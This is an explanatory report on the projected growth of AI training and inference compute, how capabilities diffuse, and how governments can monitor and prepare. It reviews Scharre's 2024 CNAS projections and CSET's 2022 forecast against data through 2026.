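# How Governments Can Prepare for a Decade of Rapid Growth in AI Computing Power

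## What computing power is and why its growth matters to governments

Computing power, or "compute", is the calculating work that goes into building and running artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations, number of chips or the cost of those chips. Since about 2010, the compute that developers use for their largest systems has grown several-fold a year. This growth makes the best systems more capable, but it also means that fewer companies can afford to build them. The cost of matching any given system then falls over time, so other companies, universities and eventually individuals can do what only the leaders could do before. Laws and defences take years to put in place, so governments have a reason to prepare early.

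### How developers build and run a model

A general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots, is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units with adjustable connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter. Developers train the network on examples instead of writing rules for the task. Typically, the network predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the true word and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes pre-training, the stage that uses the most computing power, as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses, for instance by rewarding answers that people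 prefer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

Every adjustment to a model's weights consists of multiplications and additions. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, named after the format in which computers store numbers with fractional parts. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that no publicly known model had yet passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. The largest training runs probably passed that mark in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the expert assessment on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. A run of that size would take about 3,200 years on one chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second,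 or five and a half weeks on 30,000 such chips running constantly.

Running the finished model takes inference compute. One copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, but popular services answer so many requests that most AI compute goes to inference, according to Sastry and colleagues. Amazon's cloud division put the share at 90 percent of its own workload. Extra inference compute can now also improve a model's answers. Reasoning systems write out long intermediate steps before they reply, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing part of recent progress to post-training and to extra computation during use. Training compute is therefore a less complete guide to a system's abilities than it used to be.

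Larger training runs have tended to produce better models fairly regularly. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls as a power of training compute, provided that the network and its data grow too. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining removable error. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent of 0.093 in small language models, which means that fraction is about a fifth. Scaling laws predict error on the training task much better than they predict particular skills. Performance on an individual task can jump suddenly, although some researchers attribute part of the suddenness to all-or-nothing scoring.

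### What the growth consists of

Two identities help to keep the sources of growth apart. The first concerns the raw quantity of compute:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in hardware price-performance

Hardware price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of chips provides. If a developer spends three times as much as last year on chips with 1.4 times the price-performance, its compute grows 4.2-fold for runs of the same length. The historical proportions are similar. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used in notable systems doubled about every six months, while the price-performance of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most training, doubled every two to two and a half years. Most of the growth therefore came from higher spending. This matters for policy because higher spending adds computing power only for the developer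 with the budget, whereas cheaper chips help every buyer.

The second identity adds better methods:

growth in effective compute = growth in compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a training method needs to reach a given performance. If a new method matches last year's result with half the operations, each operation is worth two of the old ones. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. The conventional formula is C = A · T, where C is an index of capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Analysts can seldom observe A directly, so they estimate it as the improvement that T does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity growth.

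Multiplying the two terms assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and there is now good reason to doubt this. Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt older training methods, switched innovations on and off, and measured each one's "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match the old method. In small networks, all the changes they tested together gave a gain of less than tenfold. Switching from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, which underlies today's language models, gave a gain of 7.9-fold at a modest performance target and 29-fold at a harder one. Extended to 2023 compute budgets, their measurements imply a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. Two changes whose benefit depends on scale, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data, account for 88 percent of that gain on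 a logarithmic scale. An earlier estimate, which made no allowance for scale, put the gain over the same period at 22,000-fold.

This is a long extrapolation from networks of at most 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues say the exact multipliers are sensitive to the measured slope for the LSTM. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* nevertheless treats the case against C = A · T as conclusive, and offers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them. It also mentions a less mechanical explanation, that developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from test scores, leaves the question of scale dependence to future work. The second identity is still useful bookkeeping for a developer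 near the frontier, but it probably overstates the gain for a university department.

### How capability can concentrate and spread at once

Cheaper compute and better algorithms might seem bound to level the field. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show why they need not. Their model starts from an investment i in dollars. Hardware price-performance, written as a function f_h, converts the money into a compute budget b, so that b = f_h(i). Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the budget into performance p, so that p = f_a(b). Together:

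p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as prediction error. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solve coding problems, and it may appear rather abruptly once performance passes some level. As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance requires less investment. This access effect brings a given capability within reach of more actors. The same investment also buys better performance, and this performance effect raises performance for everyone, including the largest spenders. Pilz and colleagues took both effects from earlier work by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe on the efficient use of data.

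The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

Three hypothetical developers with fixed budgets of $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million illustrate both effects together. At the first date, $1 million buys one unit of effective compute. By the second date, chips cost half as much per operation and algorithms are five times as efficient, so $1 million buys ten units. Capability X requires 500 units, and the more advanced capability Y requires 5,000.

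| Developer | Budget | First date | Second date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $1 billion | 1,000 units: X | 10,000 units: X and Y |
| Middling | $100 million | 100 units: neither | 1,000 units: X |
| Small | $1 million | 1 unit: neither | 10 units: neither |

The cost of training a model with X has fallen from $500 million to $50 million, so the mid-sized developer can now train one. Meanwhile, the large developer has moved on to Y, which nobody else can build. The small developer won't be able to train a model with X until the cost falls by another factor of 50.

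Diffusion is researchers' term for the spread of a capability from its first developers to many actors. The lag is the time between the capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its appearance in a model that others can obtain. In this simple setting, if the leader spends R times as much as a follower and the two kinds of efficiency together multiply by g each year, the follower reaches the capability log R / log g years later. If efficiency triples every year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget lags by about two years, and one with a thousandth lags by a little over six. These figures depend on the formula's assumptions. Pilz and colleagues present their curves as conceptual and make no claim about their slopes.

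### Where the simple model gives way

The simple model assumes that budgets stay constant, everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and each actor can use only the AI systems it has trained. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions, and the corrections shift the model's results in different directions.

The leading developers have raised their budgets much faster than anyone else, from $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported figure of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Rising spending increases R, so fewer developers can imitate each new capability at first, and the lag in the formula above grows. Efficiency gains also reach developers unevenly. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4, and several large companies design their own chips. Secret methods spread when they leak, when employees change jobs, or when someone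 else has the same idea. Even without secrecy, the scale dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found makes the gains uneven. In the table, the large developer might gain thirtyfold from the new algorithms and chips while the small one gains threefold.

The leaders' advantage shrinks when a task has a limit on useful performance. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, and a voice control with a fixed list of commands gains nothing from better recognition of rare words. Once the best system is as good as the job requires, the performance effect no longer helps the leaders, while the access effect lets everyone else catch up. Steeply diminishing returns narrow the lead in much the same way, even before performance reaches that limit.

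A leading AI developer may keep its market even after losing its technical advantage. Pilz and colleagues point to winner-takes-all effects, in which the early leader builds its model into products that customers find hard to leave, or uses early profits to reach a scale at which rivals cannot match its costs. A slight edge in performance may also be worth a great deal where people compete directly, as in securities trading or a lawsuit. A competition authority and a security agency could therefore draw opposite conclusions about how worrying the same technical lag is.

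The largest departure from the model is that many users never train anything. They can pay for access to a leader's system through a web interface, which lets the developer keep control and refuse harmful requests. Or the developer can publish the weights. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, as Meta allowed with Llama 2 in July 2023. Publication eliminates the lag for that capability and cannot be reversed. Someone who stole the weights would gain the capability in a similar way. Developers can also use a cheaper method, distillation, to train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot advance the frontier, because it requires a stronger model to learn from, but can speed up the spread of capabilities even from models whose weights are private. The cost of training from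 scratch thus sets an upper limit on how long a capability stays with its first developers, and the actual time is often much shorter.

### Why compute attracts policymakers

Compute is the input to AI models that governments can control most easily. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone with a copy can share them at almost no cost. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to direct it. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, name four properties that set compute apart.

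Large concentrations of AI computing power are detectable. A training cluster can fill a building the size of several football fields, and 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Such a site is usually visible in satellite images, though a determined state might build underground. The images cannot show what work is going on inside, since most large data centres also handle ordinary computing. A regulator depends on the owner's records to find out, and customers have a legitimate interest in keeping those private.

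Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can decide who uses it, and a cloud company (one that rents out computers over the internet) can cut off a customer. Two users cannot use the same capacity at once. A formula is much harder to control. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

The third property is that compute is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a measurable speed, memory and rate of communication with neighbouring chips. US export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. Legislators can also set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, which is more precise than a phrase such as "highly capable".

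Finally, only a few companies supply the chips that provide AI computing power. In early 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPU design. Rules that bind a handful of companies can therefore cover nearly the whole supply. However, market shares can shift, and critics of US chip export controls worry that the controls push China to build its own supply chain.

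According to Sastry and colleagues, these properties could help governments to see who is developing what, to steer computing resources towards some uses and away from others, and to enforce rules. The nineteen coauthors differ considerably over which measures would be wise. Their case is strongest for frontier models. A specialised model can have important effects with very little compute: AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. The access effect also steadily lowers the amount of compute each dangerous capability requires, so a limit that covers a capability this year may not cover it a few years later. Controlling compute therefore gives governments more time, and how much depends on the lag between the first developers to reach a capability and those who follow.

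### Three tasks for governments

Governments first need to see what developers are building. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should measure AI continuously themselves instead of holding occasional meetings with experts, including by tracking the shares of talent, data and computing resources that different actors control. Technologies that later surprised governments, such as the synthetic media behind deepfakes, had been developed for years in open research that anyone could have followed. Without such monitoring, Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to fall further behind companies in their knowledge of AI and to pass hurried, ill-informed laws. Their proposal relied mostly on public data and tests of products already for sale. Now that leading developers disclose much less about their methods, a government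 that wants early warning probably needs reports from the companies as well.

Governments can also plan for a world in which a few companies hold the strongest systems. If large spenders reach new capabilities first, they will usually reach the dangerous ones first too. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing these companies can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", and propose mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities and arrangements for sharing the results with government. Supervision is practicable when there are only a few companies, but a great deal then depends on the judgement of a few executives. Developers may also overlook a capability until the public has the model.

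The remaining task is to plan for when dangerous capabilities become widely available. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or careless users the "critical period". The related term "adaptation buffer" refers to the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, during which society can build defences. Governments could use this time to have the leading developers' stronger models find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They could also control the physical inputs an attacker would still need, such as laboratory equipment or made-to-order DNA. Defence will not always be possible. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very good protein model that still fails to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat worse model. For such capabilities, they want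 governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread itself before anyone can be sure that restrictions are needed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because early measures may prove useless or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave a society exposed.

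## The 2024 projection of AI compute and how it has fared

A government that wants to prepare early needs some idea of how much compute the largest models will use, what they will cost to train, and how soon cheaper methods will let others match them. In March 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), which projected all three. It extended the growth rates that researchers had measured by then up to two decades into the future. By December 2026, enough time has passed to compare the first years of its projections with events.

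### The inputs and the growth of cost

Scharre started from GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, had estimated that the final training run took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $50 million. The figure of $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive gave for GPT-4 may include earlier experiments. From this starting point he applied three rates of growth:

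| Quantity | Doubling time | 95 percent interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | 7.0 months | 5.7 to 8.6 months | 3.3-fold |
| Hardware price-performance | 2.1 years | 1.6 to 2.9 years | 1.4-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency of language models | 8.4 months | 5.3 to 13 months | 2.7-fold |

Developers seldom publish what they spend, so there was no direct measurement of how fast costs were rising. Scharre inferred it by subtracting the chips' contribution from the growth in compute. In doublings per month, with 2.1 years written as 25.2 months:

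1/7.0 − 1/25.2 = 0.143 − 0.040 = 0.103

One doubling of cost therefore takes 1/0.103 months, or about 9.7, and the largest run costs about 2.4 times as much each year.

An error in the starting cost changes every later cost figure by the same factor. If GPT-4 really cost $90 million, those figures are all 1.8 times too low. An error in a growth rate matters more because it compounds. By 2036, the two ends of the interval for compute differ by a factor of 1,000. The same uncertainty seems modest when measured in dates, since the largest run reaches 10²⁸ FLOP in 2027 at the fast end of the interval and in 2029 at the slow end.

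### Two paths to 2036

The simplest projection keeps all the rates constant. Scharre does not expect this to happen, and calls the current trends unsustainable. His more restrained projection assumes that the doubling time for cost lengthens by 1.5 months every year, a number he calls arbitrary, as spending approaches what companies can afford. It also assumes that gains in chip price-performance slow from 2027 and end by 2035, because Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, in an earlier physical analysis, expected transistors to approach the size of a single silicon atom in that period.

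| Year | Cost of largest run, constant growth | FLOP, constant growth | Cost of largest run, with limits | FLOP, with limits | Ratio of FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $280 million | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | $220 million | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 |
| 2027 | $3.6 billion | 8.0 × 10²⁷ | $1.2 billion | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 3 |
| 2030 | $50 billion | 2.8 × 10²⁹ | $4.3 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 15 |
| 2033 | $600 billion | 1.0 × 10³¹ | $12 billion | 8.1 × 10²⁸ | 120 |
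| 2036 | $8 trillion | 3.5 × 10³² | $30 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁹ | 1,700 |

Costs are in 2022 dollars. By 2036, the largest training run uses 17 million times GPT-4's compute under constant growth and 10,000 times under the limits, a difference of a factor of about 1,700. Spending accounts for a factor of about 270, and the stalled chips account for the remaining factor of six. Compute in the mid-2030s therefore depends mostly on how much someone is willing to spend on a single run.

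The difference between the two projections hardly matters for planning up to about 2030. A training run with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute arrives in 2028 under constant growth and in 2030 under the limits, so a ministry preparing for such models has nearly the same deadline either way. After that, the two projections call for different institutions. A large company could carry out a $30 billion run, and a regulator can license, inspect or fine a company. A run costing $8 trillion would take about a third of the annual output of the United States, and only a state could conceivably organise it. No single set of rules designed in 2026 can suit both cases, but a government can write revision dates into its rules and decide beforehand which measurements would show which projection is coming true. The same approach suits legal thresholds set in FLOP, which Scharre also examines, because a given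 threshold goes out of date much faster under constant growth.

Better algorithms keep raising effective compute even when raw compute levels off. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, it doubles twenty times between 2022 and 2036, a gain of about a million-fold. Combined with the 10,000-fold growth in compute, this would make the largest model of 2036 equivalent to 10 billion GPT-4s in effective compute, even with both limits on compute growth. Scharre doubts his own assumption that algorithms will keep improving at this rate. If compute growth slows, researchers may put more effort into algorithms and improve them faster. Or algorithmic progress may slow as well, because researchers find improvements by experimenting at ever larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the most valuable innovations pay off mainly at large scale supports the second possibility.

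### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The same rates imply that any given capability becomes cheap quickly. Halving the compute requirement every 8.4 months and doubling the chips' price-performance every 25.2 months combine as follows:

1/8.4 + 1/25.2 = 0.159 halvings of cost a month

The cost of matching a given model thus halves every 6.3 months. From 2022 to 2026, algorithms cut the compute required by a factor of 52 and chips cut the price of each operation by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduce the cost by a factor of about 197, so matching GPT-4 falls from $50 million to roughly $250,000. The training run would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, the same order of magnitude as GPT-3's. Scharre also applies the calculation to later models. Matching a model that costs $1.5 billion in 2026 would cost $30 million in 2029 and $2 million in 2031.

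CNAS states in its summary of the report that the cost falls by roughly a factor of 1,000 within five years. At the report's own rates, the cost falls by a factor of a little over 730 in that time and reaches 1,000 about three months later. The rounding is harmless for most purposes, but it matters when using the figure to estimate when a particular capability will arrive.

The uncertainty in the rate of algorithmic progress is a much bigger problem. A doubling time of 5.3 to 13 months puts the cost of matching GPT-4's performance in 2026 anywhere from $25,000 to $1 million. Later research points to the upper part of that range. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or one doubling about every 11 months. At that rate, the 2026 cost is about $700,000. Faster improvement in chips has partly offset the slower algorithmic progress. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute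 Landscape*, an article on a market-news site, cites an August 2026 Epoch AI analysis in which performance per dollar has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023, compared with the 39 percent that Scharre assumed. Using both revised rates gives a cost of a little over $500,000.

These amounts cover only the computation for one successful training run. They leave out salaries, data, failed experiments and the skill to get the run right the first time. They also depend on the best methods being public, but the leading companies now keep many of theirs secret. Nobody seems to have tested the projection by training a new model to GPT-4's level and publishing the cost. The price of using AI has fallen sharply. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes Epoch AI research showing that the price of a given level of performance has dropped faster than that of any other transformative technology.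 But that price also reflects competition and more efficient ways of running models, so it only indirectly supports a projection about training. The measured lags of open-weight models are better evidence of how capabilities spread.

### Training runs since 2024

Over the longer record, growth has been at least as fast as Scharre assumed. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows growth of 4.4-fold a year for notable models since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. For frontier models since 2020, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports 4.8-fold a year, well above his 3.3-fold. Part of that difference comes from training runs, which have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year. Removing that contribution leaves growth of 3.4-fold a year, close to his rate. These checks are not fully independent, since his inputs came largely from Epoch AI's data.

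The individual milestones have come later than Scharre projected. Assuming constant growth, he projected that the first training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take place in early 2024 and cost about $155 million. According to Epoch AI, the first model in its data above that mark was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. The projection was about a year early, probably in part because it started from GPT-4, which used ten times as much compute as the typical large model of its day. Scharre chose that starting point to track the most expensive model at each date, but this works only if some developer keeps training models that far above the typical one. Otherwise, compute at the frontier grows more slowly than the trend until the trend catches up with the outlier.

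OpenAI's next steps fit this explanation. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this mostly to timing. OpenAI had found that it could improve its models a great deal by expanding post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training had been a small part of total training compute, so a developer could expand it considerably without increasing the total much. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, let alone pre-training a larger one first, would have taken too long or used too much of the compute that OpenAI needed for experiments.

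Market pressure also discouraged larger pre-training runs. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, OpenAI could have waited another year and scaled up pre-training, but it needed a better product by the summer of 2025. Companies have to divide their chips between pre-training, post-training and serving customers, and for about a year pre-training was the least attractive of the three. They also lacked enough chips in one place for a much larger run. Transformer reports that many observers think these obstacles are temporary, because new data centres take time to build. Epoch AI likewise expected OpenAI to use more compute for GPT-6 than for GPT-4.5.

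It is hard to check whether that happened because there are no public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026. The best available clue concerns GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, which began reaching customers in September. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained it on 100,000 GPUs in Abilene, Texas, for 90 to 120 days. At $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour, that comes to between $500 million and $1 billion. The article does not attribute the estimate to anyone and gives no FLOP total. Assuming each chip sustained 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP.

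For 2026, Scharre's formulas give $1.5 billion and 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP under constant growth, and about $700 million and 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP if cost growth tapers. The rough figures for Astra are close to the tapering projection. They imply that the cost of the largest run has doubled every 11 to 14 months since GPT-4, compared with the projected 9.7. But this is a single uncertain data point that could easily mislead, and the next run may not fit the same projection. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has spoken of 400,000 GPUs for the next round of training. At the same prices and duration, that run would cost $2 billion to $4 billion, above the tapering projection of $1.2 billion for 2027. However, Huang has given no date for the run, and his company sells the chips.

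### Compute that goes into running models

Heffernan puts inference at roughly two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, and capacity for inference has grown faster than raw arithmetic speed. A Russian technology site reports the latest figures in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* [The combined power of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year] (2026), citing Epoch AI's comparison of all the AI chips sold up to the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The chips' combined peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI work, rose 2.6-fold, while their capacity to serve agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with many steps, rose 4.6-fold.

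The difference comes from memory. An agent that has been working for hours has a very long record of its work, and the chip has to keep fetching parts of it. Epoch AI's index estimates how many such tasks a chip can handle at once, with 262,000 tokens (short pieces of text) already in memory. By that measure, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can do the work of eight older H200s, although its advantage in raw speed is much smaller. The index calculates potential throughput, and the GB300 reached about half of that when Epoch AI tested it with a real model, Kimi K3. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because the next generation of chips should bring only about a 2.2-fold gain.

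A projection like Scharre's can therefore be accurate about training and still miss much of the growth in what AI systems do. Scharre noted that better prompting, step-by-step reasoning and combinations of models could improve a system after training, but his curves leave these improvements out. A government that watched only the size of training runs would have seen a pause in 2025, when GPT-5 appeared, even though GPT-5 was better than its predecessor.

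### The spending ceiling

Scharre set an upper limit on private spending to judge when costs would force a slowdown. He assumed that a large corporation could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training if the payoff justified it, and marked $20 billion on his charts. He based this on what companies were spending on other things. Meta's capital spending was $32 billion in 2022, and Amazon's was $59 billion. Meta spent $36 billion on virtual-reality research between 2019 and 2022 with no immediate return. Above that limit, he expected only governments to pay. For comparison, the Apollo programme cost about $25 billion a year at its peak, in 2022 dollars.

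Capital spending by the largest technology companies has since gone far above tens of billions a year. Epoch AI links the growth of training compute to a "massive surge in investment", and chip numbers give a sense of the scale. CNAS cited a report that Nvidia would ship 550,000 H100 chips in 2023. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026.

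A training run still costs far less than hundreds of billions of dollars, because capital spending pays for land, buildings, power equipment and chips that work for several years, while a single run uses some of those chips for a few months. If a company spends $30 billion on a data centre that lasts three years and trains one model on the entire site for four months, the run uses a ninth of the investment, or $3.3 billion. If the run needs only a third of the site, its share is $1.1 billion. The rest of the investment goes on experiments, other models and customers' requests. Even if each of Astra's 100,000 chips was as powerful as several H100s, its run would have occupied no more than a few percent of the world's stock of AI computing power.

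Scharre's ceiling was therefore too low as an estimate of what companies can raise, while training runs have so far cost less than his constant-growth path projected. He allowed for the first error, noting that revenue from AI could let companies spend more. But if spending doubles every 9.7 months, even a ceiling ten times as high would be reached only 32 months later.

### How far growth can go

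The first limit is the supply of chips. Their total computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But the capacity added each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If that continues, the total will eventually grow at the same rate. Training runs that grow nearly fivefold a year would then use a share of the world's chips that almost doubles annually, which cannot continue for many years while inference needs the same chips.

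Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 to longer training runs, and thinks that runs of much more than a year are unlikely under current conditions. A model that took two years to train would compete with models trained using better chips and methods. To maintain the growth in compute once runs stop getting longer, developers must expand their clusters faster or spread training over several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5.

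According to research that Heffernan cites, the computing performance of leading AI clusters has grown about 2.5-fold a year and their energy efficiency about 1.34-fold, so the power they draw has nearly doubled each year. If performance keeps growing at that rate and runs stay the same length, the largest run would grow from roughly 10²⁷ FLOP for Astra in 2026 to about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030. Lengthening the 2030 run from four months to a year would triple that to about 10²⁹ FLOP. Both 2030 figures lie between Scharre's restrained and constant-growth projections for that year.

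The electricity and money needed look attainable. Infobae estimates that 400,000 GPUs would need about 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling, which implies about 0.3 gigawatts for the 100,000 GPUs used for Astra. By 2030 the largest cluster would draw around 3.6 gigawatts, in line with the multi-gigawatt loads that Heffernan expects. If chips keep getting cheaper at the recent rate, the four-month run would cost $4 billion to $8 billion.

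At the same rates, a single training run in 2036 would cost $90 billion to $180 billion, which a company with enormous AI revenue might be able to afford. But it would also draw about 150 gigawatts. In January 2026, all the AI chips in the world needed just over 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder. Unless chips become far more efficient, or developers find a way to spread a run across data centres throughout a continent, power seems likely to slow the growth of training runs well before 2036. This projection extrapolates from one poorly documented run, so the dates could be off by several years.

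The physical limits of chips are another uncertainty. In the analysis behind Scharre's restrained path, price-performance levels off between 2027 and 2035. A later study he cites looks instead at energy efficiency and puts the fundamental limit at about 200 times the level of 2023 processors, which the industry would reach in the mid-2040s at its current pace. New designs, such as chips stacked in one package or built for a single type of model, could also bring gains after transistors stop shrinking.

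Training data may run short as well. According to one 2022 estimate, developers would exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. Scharre left data out of his model because he thought a hard limit unlikely, since companies could turn to video, sensor readings, private records and AI-generated text. Developers have kept training larger models since, so his judgement has held up so far. A shift to private data would, however, favour large companies over universities.

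### An earlier forecast of a slowdown

Two years before Scharre, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser predicted that compute would soon stop driving AI progress. In *AI and Compute* (2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), they asked how long a trend that OpenAI had measured in 2018 could last. OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, growing more than elevenfold a year.

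They found three obstacles. The first was cost, which on that trend would exceed the economic output of the United States in June 2026, or in May 2027 if the price of computation halved every two years. The second was chip supply. By the end of 2025 a single model would need every processor in every data centre for three years, and if their estimate of the supply was wrong by a factor of ten, that date would shift by only a year. The third was coordination. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, so engineers had to split each model across hundreds of processors, which then spent more and more time exchanging results. Some experts doubted that developers could split the work much further.

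Lohn and Musser argued that the trend had to break before anyone spent the national income on a model, and they thought it might already be slowing. They expected the slowdown to be gradual. They were right that growth was already slowing. Later measurements, which Scharre reviews, put the doubling time at about six months for 2010 to 2022.

CSET's predictions about what would come next have aged less well. It advised policymakers that future progress would depend more on better algorithms, hardware design and applications to particular fields, and that they should focus on talent instead of outspending rivals on compute. But compute grew four- or fivefold a year, which was enough to keep it central to the field. Managing large clusters also proved easier than expected. CSET calculated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would occupy 83,000 GPUs for a year, and treated managing such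 clusters as perhaps the main barrier to larger models. Four years later, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 GPUs. Other parts of the advice have held up better, including the warning that a few very rich research centres could dominate the field and reduce opportunities for everyone else.

Lohn and Musser used much the same method as Scharre, extending a measured growth rate until it met a limit, but their rate doubled compute every 3.4 months rather than every 7.0. Over four years, the faster rate multiplies compute by almost 18,000 and the slower one by about 116. Their trend came from six unusual years in which researchers moved from small experiments to industrial projects, and the cheap early part of such a transition can happen only once. Ryan Carey's 2018 forecast had the same flaw. Using a similar doubling time, he expected training costs to reach the $20 billion limit for private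 companies by 2021 or 2022. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra assumed that spending would grow more slowly and expected costs of $300 million to $1 billion by 2025, which looks reasonable beside the estimate for Astra a year later.

### Acting before harm appears

Scharre argues that governments should start building a framework for much more powerful models now, and that waiting for concrete harm "almost certainly will result in regulation being too late". He gives three reasons. AI develops faster than governments make policy, so if they start only after an accident, the technology will have changed by the time they finish. Developers cannot reliably predict how well a new model will perform a particular task, so there may be no specific warning. Capabilities also spread quickly once they exist, and in the worst case someone will have published the weights of a dangerous model before a legislature acts.

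One objection is that forecasts in this field are too unreliable to legislate on. Carey's dates were wrong, and a government that had followed CSET's advice in 2022 might have neglected compute just as its importance grew. Scharre's own paths for 2036 differ by a factor of 1,700, and he insists they are projections, not predictions. He also declines to say what a model with a million times GPT-4's effective compute could do. A legislator could fairly argue that a forecast of inputs is a poor basis for a law against harms that nobody can describe. Mistaken rules can also do harm, and Scharre himself notes that restrictions on releasing models could slow the improvement of algorithms.

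The objection is strong against any law whose success depends on a particular number being right a decade from now, but much weaker against his basic argument, which requires only that models become considerably more powerful in the time it takes to set up an agency. Every version of his projection supports that claim, and so do the measurements since. The milestones that came late were about a year late, which is short compared with the time a major law usually takes. His second reason also implies that the harder capabilities are to foresee, the more a government needs early access to new models and staff who can test them.

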